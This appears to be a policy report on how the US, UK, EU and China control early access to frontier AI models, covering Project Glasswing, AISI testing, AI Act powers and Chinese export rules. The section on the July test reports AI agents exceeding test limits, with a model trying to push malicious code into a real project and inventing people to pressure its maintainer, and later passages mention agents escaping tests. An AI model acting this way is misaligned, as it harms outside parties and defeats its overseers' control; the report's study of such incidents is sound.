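All these routes give access to models that the developers have already announced. For a covered frontier model in its first weeks, the developer and the US government choose the partners, and there is no published way for the Madrid bank to apply.

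### Are head starts worth it?

Glasswing's early results suggest that defenders who get a model first can find many flaws. By 22 May, the first partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

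Anthropic sells the model, so outside checks matter. Six independent security firms, with some help from Anthropic, examined 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. About 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent deserved that rating. The model therefore rates some flaws too highly, but it still finds many serious ones.

Repairing flaws takes longer than finding them. By 22 May, open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic expected more patches soon, but some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. A head start of a few weeks may therefore be enough time to find flaws but not to fix them, and adding partners would not help much unless maintainers also got more help with repairs.

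The secrecy around the government's framework is only partly justified. The NSA has good reason to keep its tests secret, but the order classifies only the testing process. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer about its secretive frontier AI framework* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a simpler threshold, based on computing power or abilities, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Similarly, the government could publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners. It may have good reason to withhold their names, since thieves could use them to decide whose accounts to steal.

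Without criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials favour friendly companies, and there is no public proof that they do. Critics with different politics have criticised the system in similar terms. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had described the executive order in much the same way in June.

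Foreign organisations benefit from Glasswing even if they never join it, because a patch to Firefox or Linux protects users everywhere. These patches don't protect the Madrid bank's own payment software, which only the bank or its contractors can inspect. Attackers can also use a published patch to find the original flaw, which endangers anyone slow to install the patch.

Time is the bank's main problem. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. If the bank spends most of that period waiting for access, it will have little or no head start over attackers. US rules can't extend the period much, because they don't bind Chinese developers and the framework doesn't restrict open-weight models.

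Each additional user brings some risk, since an employee could misuse the model or a thief could take over an account. That is a good reason to check an applicant's security, as Anthropic does through its tiers, but nationality is a poor substitute for those checks. The executive order is meant to get advanced tools to America's rural hospitals and community banks, many of which would probably have more trouble protecting an account than a large bank in Madrid.

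## Britain's AI Security Institute: foreign testing by voluntary agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested American models since 2023 to assess how dangerous they are, often before release, although it has no legal power to demand them. In September 2026 Anthropic released a model without giving it to AISI, and reports followed that the White House wanted American testers to go first.

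### What each side gets

The British government set up AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that developers' own safety research had no common standard, and that only governments could test for national-security risks, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report republished by the Indian Express, said AISI had roughly 100 staff, some from the intelligence agencies, and £360 million in government funding. AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

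CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that AISI cannot impose decisions on companies. Asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). A statute might not help much, because even if Parliament made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, a developer could avoid it by launching elsewhere first.

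AISI relies instead on voluntary agreements. CEPA lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies that have agreed to share models before deployment. According to AISI, the British government's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere all include commitments to work with the institute. Its research partnership with Google DeepMind provides for shared data and joint publications.

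Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the agreements work, and the public may never find out if a developer does not give AISI early access. In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether four other developers had given AISI early access to their models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

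AISI gets more access than an ordinary customer. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI gave it "helpful-only" versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which do not refuse harmful requests. Anthropic let British and American testers attack successive versions of the filters on two Claude models. Testers can learn from these arrangements what a model could do if someone got past its safeguards, and the developer does not have to hand over the weights.

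In return, the developer learns about faults it has missed and gets an outside assessment that is more credible than its own. CEPA reports that AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them before release. Xander Davies, who leads an AISI team that attacks models' safeguards, told the New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back.

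Because AISI depends on developers' goodwill, it might go easy on them. Its record is fairly reassuring, since it has reported major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. But a developer that dislikes a finding can still withhold its next model.

### September and October 2026

Until the autumn, AISI had unusually good access to Anthropic's models. In April it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations given access to both Mythos and Fable before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

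Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The company said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and promised to work with the US government to add domestic and international partners. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI, which had never before missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. Unnamed British officials told the newspaper they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

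The Cabinet Office responded on the record that AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release the previous week. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that people in Britain still feared Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the gap that month in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. Byrne had written on 7 September to complain that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to the committee's request for a meeting (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). De Zoete's letter, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, said that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. According to Mint,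 it also said that AISI could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", which does not promise access to every important model.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the story on enikos.gr, attributes it to one person familiar with the matter and one senior US official.

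A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). All of these sources were anonymous. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply. The request is therefore well sourced but not official, and its wording is not public. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, but the company has not said that it withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request.

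In an official ministerial statement on 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". Argon is a Google model, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express notes that the announcement did not name all the models under test, so it does not show that AISI had received Mythos 5.1. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

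Narayan credited the renewed testing to conversations with the Americans and warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". University of Oxford researchers had given Parliament a similar warning in July, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access to the most advanced AI*. They cited the June order against Anthropic as proof of how quickly a decision abroad can cut off access.

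### Why each government wants early access

The senior US official gave Politico two reasons: Washington wants to make sure American systems are secure before developers share a model with partners, and the developers are "American companies". The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra is consistent with that policy if American testers had already finished with the model, but nobody has published the order in which the two governments tested it.

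The first reason is a good one for delaying a public release, because the delay gives American defenders a head start. It is a weaker reason to delay a tester's access, because AISI studies a model under restricted access and its findings could help American defenders too. The remaining danger is that the model, or knowledge of how to misuse it, might leak from the tester. The second reason is about ownership and would apply equally to a harmless model.

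Britain wants to test foreign models early enough to warn people about their risks. About a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, ministers cited AISI's test results in the government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*. AISI had found the model substantially better at attacking computer systems than any it had tested before, and estimated that such abilities were now doubling every four months instead of every eight. British businesses such as banks could act on this warning without access to the model.

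Britain also wants its own evidence. If it depended on American tests, some of which are classified, it would have to trust another government's account of the risks to British systems. AISI can use knowledge from British intelligence agencies that the developers, and perhaps the American testers, don't have.

### Home government first, allies second

When the home government tests a model first, allies get nothing until it has finished, and neither government has published a deadline for finishing. By contrast, the transfer windows in European data-protection law allow data transfers to continue until a fixed date.

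Executive Order 14409 gives US officials a 30-day lead over other trusted partners. This might limit how long Britain has to wait, but it is unclear whether AISI counts as a trusted partner, and the order does not require developers to admit foreign testers after the 30 days end.

The two known cases give only a rough idea of the delay. When Narayan spoke on 12 October, 41 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1, he did not say whether AISI had the model. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model to hunt security bugs*, Google announced Argon on 30 September, when it was still going through the US pre-release process and only selected cyber defenders could use it. AISI was testing Argon within 12 days of the announcement, but the date American testers first received it is not public.

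Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented closed-weight model, gives it to US officials on 1 March and plans a public launch on 10 April. If the officials take their full 30 days, AISI can start testing on 31 March and has ten days before the launch. If the developer launches as soon as the American review ends, AISI has no time to test the model before its release.

Ten days is enough to find and fix some faults. Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from a new version of ChatGPT. Burges Salmon reports that when American testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. A developer can also tighten Heron's filters or delay access for riskier users.

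Changing the model itself is much harder at that stage. If AISI found that Heron deceived its users during long tasks, the developer might have to retrain it, repeat the tests and postpone the launch. A foreign institute with no legal power would have to persuade the developer to do this after the American government had already completed its review. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) adds that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Even a long testing period before launch would come too late for those risks.

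Late testing is still useful for a closed-weight model because the developer can fix the model after launch. If Heron's developer intended to publish the weights, AISI would need to finish testing before their release.

The US government could keep its priority and still limit the delay. For example, it could let AISI begin testing after 15 days unless officials gave a specific reason to wait, and ask AISI to report serious flaws to American defenders first. This would address the stated concern about American systems and leave Britain some time to influence the release. The arrangement would not help if the US government doubted that AISI could contain the model.

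### The July test

Such a doubt had some basis. On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems and found that AI agents in a hacking test had acted against real people and organisations.

The agents were supposed to attack a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test's limits. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm from the incident.

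AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. As a "trusted testing partner", it had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure what a capable attacker might achieve. Some of the tasks were misconfigured and wrongly appeared to the agent to be impossible within the rules. AISI accepts that the misconfiguration does not fully explain what happened, because the agent sometimes misbehaved even with the right instructions.

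AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. General security monitoring caught it, because AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran. "You just don't test without monitoring," Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. In the same article, the AI evaluator Marius Hobbhahn called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

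AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests on all models for most of September 2026. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its work, after tightening control of internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests. Early access to Mythos 5.1 during the pause would have been less useful to AISI than usual, though it could still have run other tests.

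Much of the existing advice on access concerns testers who steal or leak something. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven risks, including model theft, stolen login details and access that continues after it should have ended. It recommends measures such as giving testers only the access they need and only for a limited time. The paper had Google's support and does not cover access by government regulators, but the same precautions make sense for AISI. They would not have been enough in the July incident, when the people with access were authorised and the model itself caused the trouble.

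A developer that switches off its filters for a tester therefore needs to know what safeguards the tester will use instead. It could require the tester to block all internet connections except those a task needs, to watch each run live with the power to stop it, and to report accidents promptly. AISI (2026) now accepts the underlying principle that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests.

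These conditions should apply to American testers too. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test that same month, and Scientific American reports that Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected earlier tests to the internet.

AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert. The American reasons reported in September do not include the incident. If a tester lost access for disclosing an accident, others would have a reason to hide theirs, so an access agreement should set a heavier penalty for concealing an accident than for the accident itself.

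## The European Union: access by law and by negotiation

Unlike Britain, the European Union can order a foreign developer to let officials test a model, and fine the developer for refusing. This power comes from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. But the power covers only models within the Act's scope, usually those on the European market. When ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, wanted to test Anthropic's Mythos models, it had to negotiate, and more than three months passed between Anthropic's offer and the first tests.

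### When the Act reaches a foreign developer

The Act applies to any company, wherever it is based, that places a general-purpose model on the EU market (text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of business, even free of charge. A San Francisco developer that sells hosted access to a customer in Lyon therefore comes under the Act, even though the weights never leave the United States. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that internal use also counts if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

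Developers of the most capable models have extra duties because of "systemic risk", meaning dangers specific to such models that could affect the EU on a large scale, such as making major cyberattacks easier. These developers must assess and reduce the risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents.

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market (Article 2(8), reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026). The duties begin once the developer places the model on the market, according to an explanatory passage quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024).

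The Act probably does not apply if the developer of Heron, the invented closed-weight model, uses it only to write its own research code in California, or if it then offers Heron to ten American companies. If the developer adds a Danish bank, the Commission could argue that Heron is now on the EU market, while the developer might reply that a closed security trial with one customer does not count as supplying the market. Nobody has settled how the Act treats a programme like Anthropic's Project Glasswing, so a cautious developer has a reason to leave Europeans out of the first stages of a release.

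### What the Commission can demand

In the European Commission's online text of the Act, updated in July 2026, Article 91 covers demands for documents, Article 92 covers access to models, Article 93 covers corrective measures and Article 101 covers fines.

Under Article 91 the Commission can request the documents that the Act already requires a developer to keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance. It can also make a request on behalf of its scientific panel of independent experts if the panel gives good reasons. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers.

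Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives, and it can act only if the documents were not enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk, typically after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

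Source code here means the programs that train or run a model, not its weights, which Article 92 does not mention. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" might cover an inspection on the developer's premises, or even a copy of the weights, but a developer would surely contest a demand for a copy if access through an API were enough.

If the Commission is dissatisfied, it can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding. A developer can realistically recall a model it hosts, but not weights that people have already downloaded.

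The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the developer intentionally or negligently refuses access, withholds documents or ignores a requested measure. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Anthropic had no formal hearing of this kind before the US government's June order took effect.

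Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to keep what they learn confidential, and Recital 167 lists trade secrets, intellectual property, national security and classified information among the things they must protect. Officials may ask only for data they strictly need, and must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with a regulator outside the EU if an agreement with that country guarantees adequate confidentiality. These duties address developers' fear of leaks to competitors, but they are less likely to satisfy the US government, which has no say under the Act in who sees an American model.

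### Outside evaluators

The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. The Chinese developers Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list, so they would have to show compliance another way.

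*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the chapter on the most capable models, calls for qualified independent evaluators to test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, proper information security, and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. The developer should give them enough computing power and suitable access, which can include a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, the model's written reasoning, and readings from inside the model as it runs.

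Under the Code, at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most tests. If US officials take their full 30 days with an American developer's new model and outside evaluators can start only afterwards, the two reviews would take about 58 days. Running them at the same time would avoid the delay, but the White House has reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep models from Britain's testers until Americans have finished. It is unknown whether it would ask the same about private evaluators.

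A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has been through the process, or if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it could become an excuse if developers offer too little money or access to attract good ones.

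After launch, developers should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access for further research, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. Developers may not train on the test inputs or outputs without permission, which limits data contamination. They also may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. They normally cannot delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days, so they cannot suppress unfavorable results.

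None of this guarantees that a European institution will test a model. The qualifications do not include nationality, so an American company could meet them with American evaluators working in California. Each signatory must still send the AI Office a report before placing a model on the market. The report covers the tasks, elicitation methods and scores, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The office can ask for more samples, so it may receive most of the kinds of evaluation data that developers are reluctant to send abroad.

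The Code also lists staged release as a safety measure, with examples such as limiting an API to vetted users and initially withholding weights. European officials who object to being left out of an early release therefore have to object to the choice of users rather than to restricted access itself.

### Foreign approvals do not count

The Act's route for foreign testing organisations is in a different part of the law. *Article 39*, also in the Commission's online text, concerns high-risk AI systems, such as some that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Certain high-risk systems need a certificate from an approved assessment body before sale. If the EU has an agreement with another country, a body there may issue these certificates, provided it meets the Act's requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. The recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* links this to the EU's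 trade commitments on mutual recognition of test results.

General-purpose models do not need such a certificate, so foreign bodies have none to issue under Article 39. The Act also has no equivalent of a GDPR adequacy decision for these models, so the Commission cannot declare American or British oversight adequate and exempt models that have passed it. A developer may send the AI Office a favourable report from a foreign government's testers as evidence, but the office does not have to accept it.

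The Code's rule on similarly safe models comes closest to equivalence, but it compares models rather than countries. A model launched since the Code's publication can serve as the safe reference only if it has gone through the full risk process and the AI Office has its report, so US government approval alone would not be enough.

### ENISA's wait for Mythos

When Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute received it and no EU body did. The Commission then held several weeks of talks with the company, including a meeting in San Francisco in late May. According to Pulcini in *Cybersicurezza*, Anthropic offered ENISA access on 31 May. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* (2026) described the offer as membership of Project Glasswing, whose members may use the model only for defence.

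The Financial Times listed ENISA among Glasswing's recipients in early June, but after Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on 9 June, an ENISA spokesperson told Pulcini that the agency still had no access because the two sides had not agreed terms. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) reported that a sensitive point was how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems in return. If so, ENISA had good reason to be careful, because an outside company with access to those systems could itself become a security risk.

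The US order of 12 June further complicated negotiations that were already stuck on the type and scope of ENISA's access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

On 10 September, 102 days after the offer, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 nine days before his statement, and Regnier said ENISA would not get it. The agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

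Britain had a Mythos model five months earlier, but this is weak evidence that British expertise and good relations worked better than European law. For most of that time the Commission could not use its enforcement powers, which might not have covered a model with so few users anyway. The powers took effect in August, 39 days before Regnier's announcement, and may have made Anthropic more willing to settle, but he credited only "constructive engagement". In any case, neither Britain's testers nor ENISA received Mythos 5.1 at its launch.

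The two European routes also serve different purposes. ENISA studies how a model might help attackers or defenders, and the Act gives it no power to demand a model. The AI Office checks whether the developer is meeting its legal duties. If ENISA found a serious fault in Mythos 5, the AI Office could use the finding as a reason to ask questions, but only if ENISA's terms let it share the finding. Neither side appears to have published those terms. Techzine reports that Glasswing partners in general may share findings with regulators.

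A negotiated arrangement can start before a model reaches the market, when the Commission may have no legal right to access it. It can also cover one version of a model but not the next, as ENISA found within days.

### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

In July 2026, the same month that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured an environment that was supposed to be simulated, which gave Claude real internet access. Claude got in by fairly simple means, such as exploiting weak passwords.

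The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, convened the scientific panel on 9 October. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that, on the panel's advice, the AI Office asked Anthropic and OpenAI about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected European organisations, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek reports that the Commission sent each company two requests and received the replies on 24 November.

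The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 4 December. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published that day, cites unnamed people who expected it to do so in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has so far used its power to request information, and there is no public sign that it has demanded access to either company's models.

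The companies' strongest defence is probably the Act's exclusion for testing before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers think it puts the incidents outside the Act. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during a test but do apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

This reading makes sense as policy, because a model that escapes can do as much damage as one on sale. It fits the text less well, because the Act's duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and a company whose model escapes has not supplied it to anybody. The Commission may be able to rely on another sentence in Article 2(8), under which the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials of a system for its intended purpose,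 and these companies intended, and perhaps believed, their tests to be contained.

The Commission has a more promising argument if any of the models were already on sale in the EU. The exclusion covers only work done before a model goes on sale, so a company could not rely on it for later tests of that model. A separate exclusion, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers models made and used solely for scientific research, which does not describe a commercial model well. People familiar with the matter also told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That would shift attention from the escape to whether the company had properly assessed what its models might do.

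The companies might also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for what happened in July. They disclosed the incidents before the Commission gained its power to fine them on 2 August, although the duties themselves had applied to new models for a year. The Commission would have a stronger case over anything they failed to correct or report afterwards.

### When an EU demand meets a US restriction

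An investigation could also leave a developer with conflicting orders from two governments. Suppose a developer sells a model called Heron across the EU through an API, with filters that block requests for help with hacking. In March the scientific panel warns that Heron might be able to attack power grids. The AI Office finds the developer's test results inconclusive and uses Article 92 to request a version without filters by 30 April. On 10 April the US Commerce Department sends the developer a letter, like the one Anthropic received in June, requiring a licence before any foreign person uses that version.

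The developer risks criminal and civil penalties at home if it gives the AI Office access without a licence, but the Commission can fine it if it refuses. The maximum fine would be €600 million on a worldwide turnover of €20 billion. Article 101 has no exception for a company whose own government forbids it to comply. The developer could still argue that it had no real choice, and the Commission must consider proportionality when it sets the fine. The Court of Justice would make the final decision, and it has never decided such a case.

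The developer could escape future demands by withdrawing Heron from the EU, but it might still be fined for the refusal. The Commission might also restrict Heron, since Article 93 does not require it to finish an evaluation first. European data-protection law resolves a similar conflict by stopping the data transfers. In this case, European customers would lose a tool they rely on, because of a dispute about a version they had never been offered. The threat of a restriction would worry a developer with many European customers, but the US government knows that carrying it out would also hurt those customers.

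A compromise is more likely. The developer could apply for a licence that names the AI Office's testers, and the Commission could extend its deadline while Commerce decides. If Commerce took too long, the Commission could appoint American experts to test Heron in the United States. They are not foreign persons, so a letter like the one from June would not stop them from using Heron.

The experts would then have to report to Brussels. Sending a score would probably cause little trouble, but a transcript in which Heron wrote working attack code might itself be controlled technology and need another licence. The AI Office could end up with a conclusion it cannot check, written by experts whom it chose but who are subject to American law. That would still be better evidence than the developer's word, and it would let the Commission decide whether to ask for stronger filters.

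The Commission would be in a much weaker position if Heron were available only to American organisations, as Mythos 5.1 was at its launch. Article 92 would probably not apply, and the Commission would have no European sales to restrict. ENISA could ask for access, but the developer could refuse, or the US government could block access.

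## China's draft export rules for AI models

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed requiring developers to get a licence before sending the weights of China's most advanced models abroad. The proposal, Announcement 48, would still let foreigners use those models through hosted access, a form of access that the US Commerce Department had restricted in June. The public could comment until 15 November, and no final rules appear to have followed by early December. One part of the announcement took effect immediately, requiring companies to register exports of the listed technologies with the Ministry of Commerce before making them.

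### The export catalogue

The announcement would expand China's catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, the government first published the catalogue in 2001 and revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones.

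To get a licence, a company first applies to its provincial commerce department so that officials can review the technology before a contract is signed. After signing, the company applies for the licence itself. A Mondaq commentary written before the 2025 revision says that officials decide case by case, that nobody can look up the results, and that few companies with possibly restricted technology had applied.

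The catalogue has covered some AI since 2020, when Beijing added recommendation algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its US assets. More recent additions have mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and batteries. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes the catalogue as a list of dependencies that China can use as leverage over other countries.

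The draft adds 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six prohibited and 17 restricted AI entries (*技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, 2026). The prohibited entries include software that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, models trained on "core data" (the state's most sensitive category), and high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The restricted entries include large models, chip design, voice recognition and AI tools for finding software flaws.

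### Which models would need a licence

The main entry on large models covers their "core technology", meaning their weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and methods for training or running them more efficiently. A model falls under the entry if its training took at least 10^26 operations, it has at least two trillion weights, or it is among the world's ten best. Any one of these is enough, according to both ChinaTalk and Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

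A separate entry restricts models trained on "important data", whatever their size. Because the entries are separate, a hospital's small diagnostic model might need a licence, and the developer of a three-trillion-weight model could not avoid one by keeping important data out of its training. Some press accounts combined the two entries. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes a restriction on models that were trained on important data and also have two trillion weights or a top-ten ranking, which would exempt large models trained without important data.

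The limit of 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the abandoned US classification 4E091, covers almost no models for now. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, as of 20 October, the most heavily trained Chinese models had used only about 2 × 10^25. The size limit matters more because four Chinese models exceeded it, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. Several other developers had models of around a trillion weights and could easily double that in their next releases.

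The two limits give such different results because Chinese developers are short of advanced chips. They often build "mixture of experts" models, which use only a small part of their weights for each piece of text. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion weights in total and 95 billion in use at a time. At about six operations per active weight, each piece of training text takes 5.7 × 10^11 operations, so the model would need about 175 trillion pieces to reach 10^26 operations. It exceeds the limit on weights however long it is trained, but a developer that wanted to avoid a licence could build a model with 1.9 trillion weights instead.

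The top-ten test is much vaguer. A note to the draft refers to public rankings by leading Chinese and foreign testers and large industrial platforms, but doesn't name any ranking body. The rankings can be based on overall performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency or the number of calls a model receives worldwide, so a cheap, popular model could qualify without being especially capable. *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, by Rogin and Frankel, reports that Chinese models already handled close to 60 per cent of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. Ranked by usage, the top ten probably includes several models well below two trillion weights.

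Developers may also struggle to tell whether they have used important data. China's internet regulator defines it broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* notes that only some industries have detailed rules for identifying it, and that car-making is the furthest ahead.

The draft exempts a model from the important-data entry if the data was legally available to the public, or if important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training material. The second exemption applies only if the data did not substantially improve research in the field concerned, the developer took security measures, and the model does not reproduce the data in its answers. For a model trained on 17 trillion pieces of text, 0.1 per cent would be 17 billion pieces. A model over the size limit is still covered by the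 draft rules even if it meets either exemption.

### Access, deployment and publication

In answers to reporters, which the Chinese news site ITHome published in full, the Ministry of Commerce said the rules' effect on business abroad would depend mainly on whether restricted technology leaves China. A customer in Jakarta who sends prompts to a server in Shanghai receives the model's output, not the model itself, so this is not a technology export. Deploying the model on servers overseas is an export, even if the Chinese developer still owns the model and runs the servers.

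| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | Outside the model controls |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the model controls |
| Weights on the developer's own servers abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Unpublished weights supplied to a foreign customer | Export, with an ordinary licence |
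| First publication of the weights | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Weights already published | Outside the controls |

This is clearer than the previous position, under which the Mondaq commentary warned that letting foreigners call an algorithm remotely might itself be a technology export. Jincheng Tongda & Neal still advise some caution, because a company that also sends its API customers model files or restricted technical documents could not rely on the exclusion. They add that "lightweight" has not been defined. A compressed model on a phone abroad still puts weights outside China, and a developer could be tempted to call a fairly powerful model lightweight.

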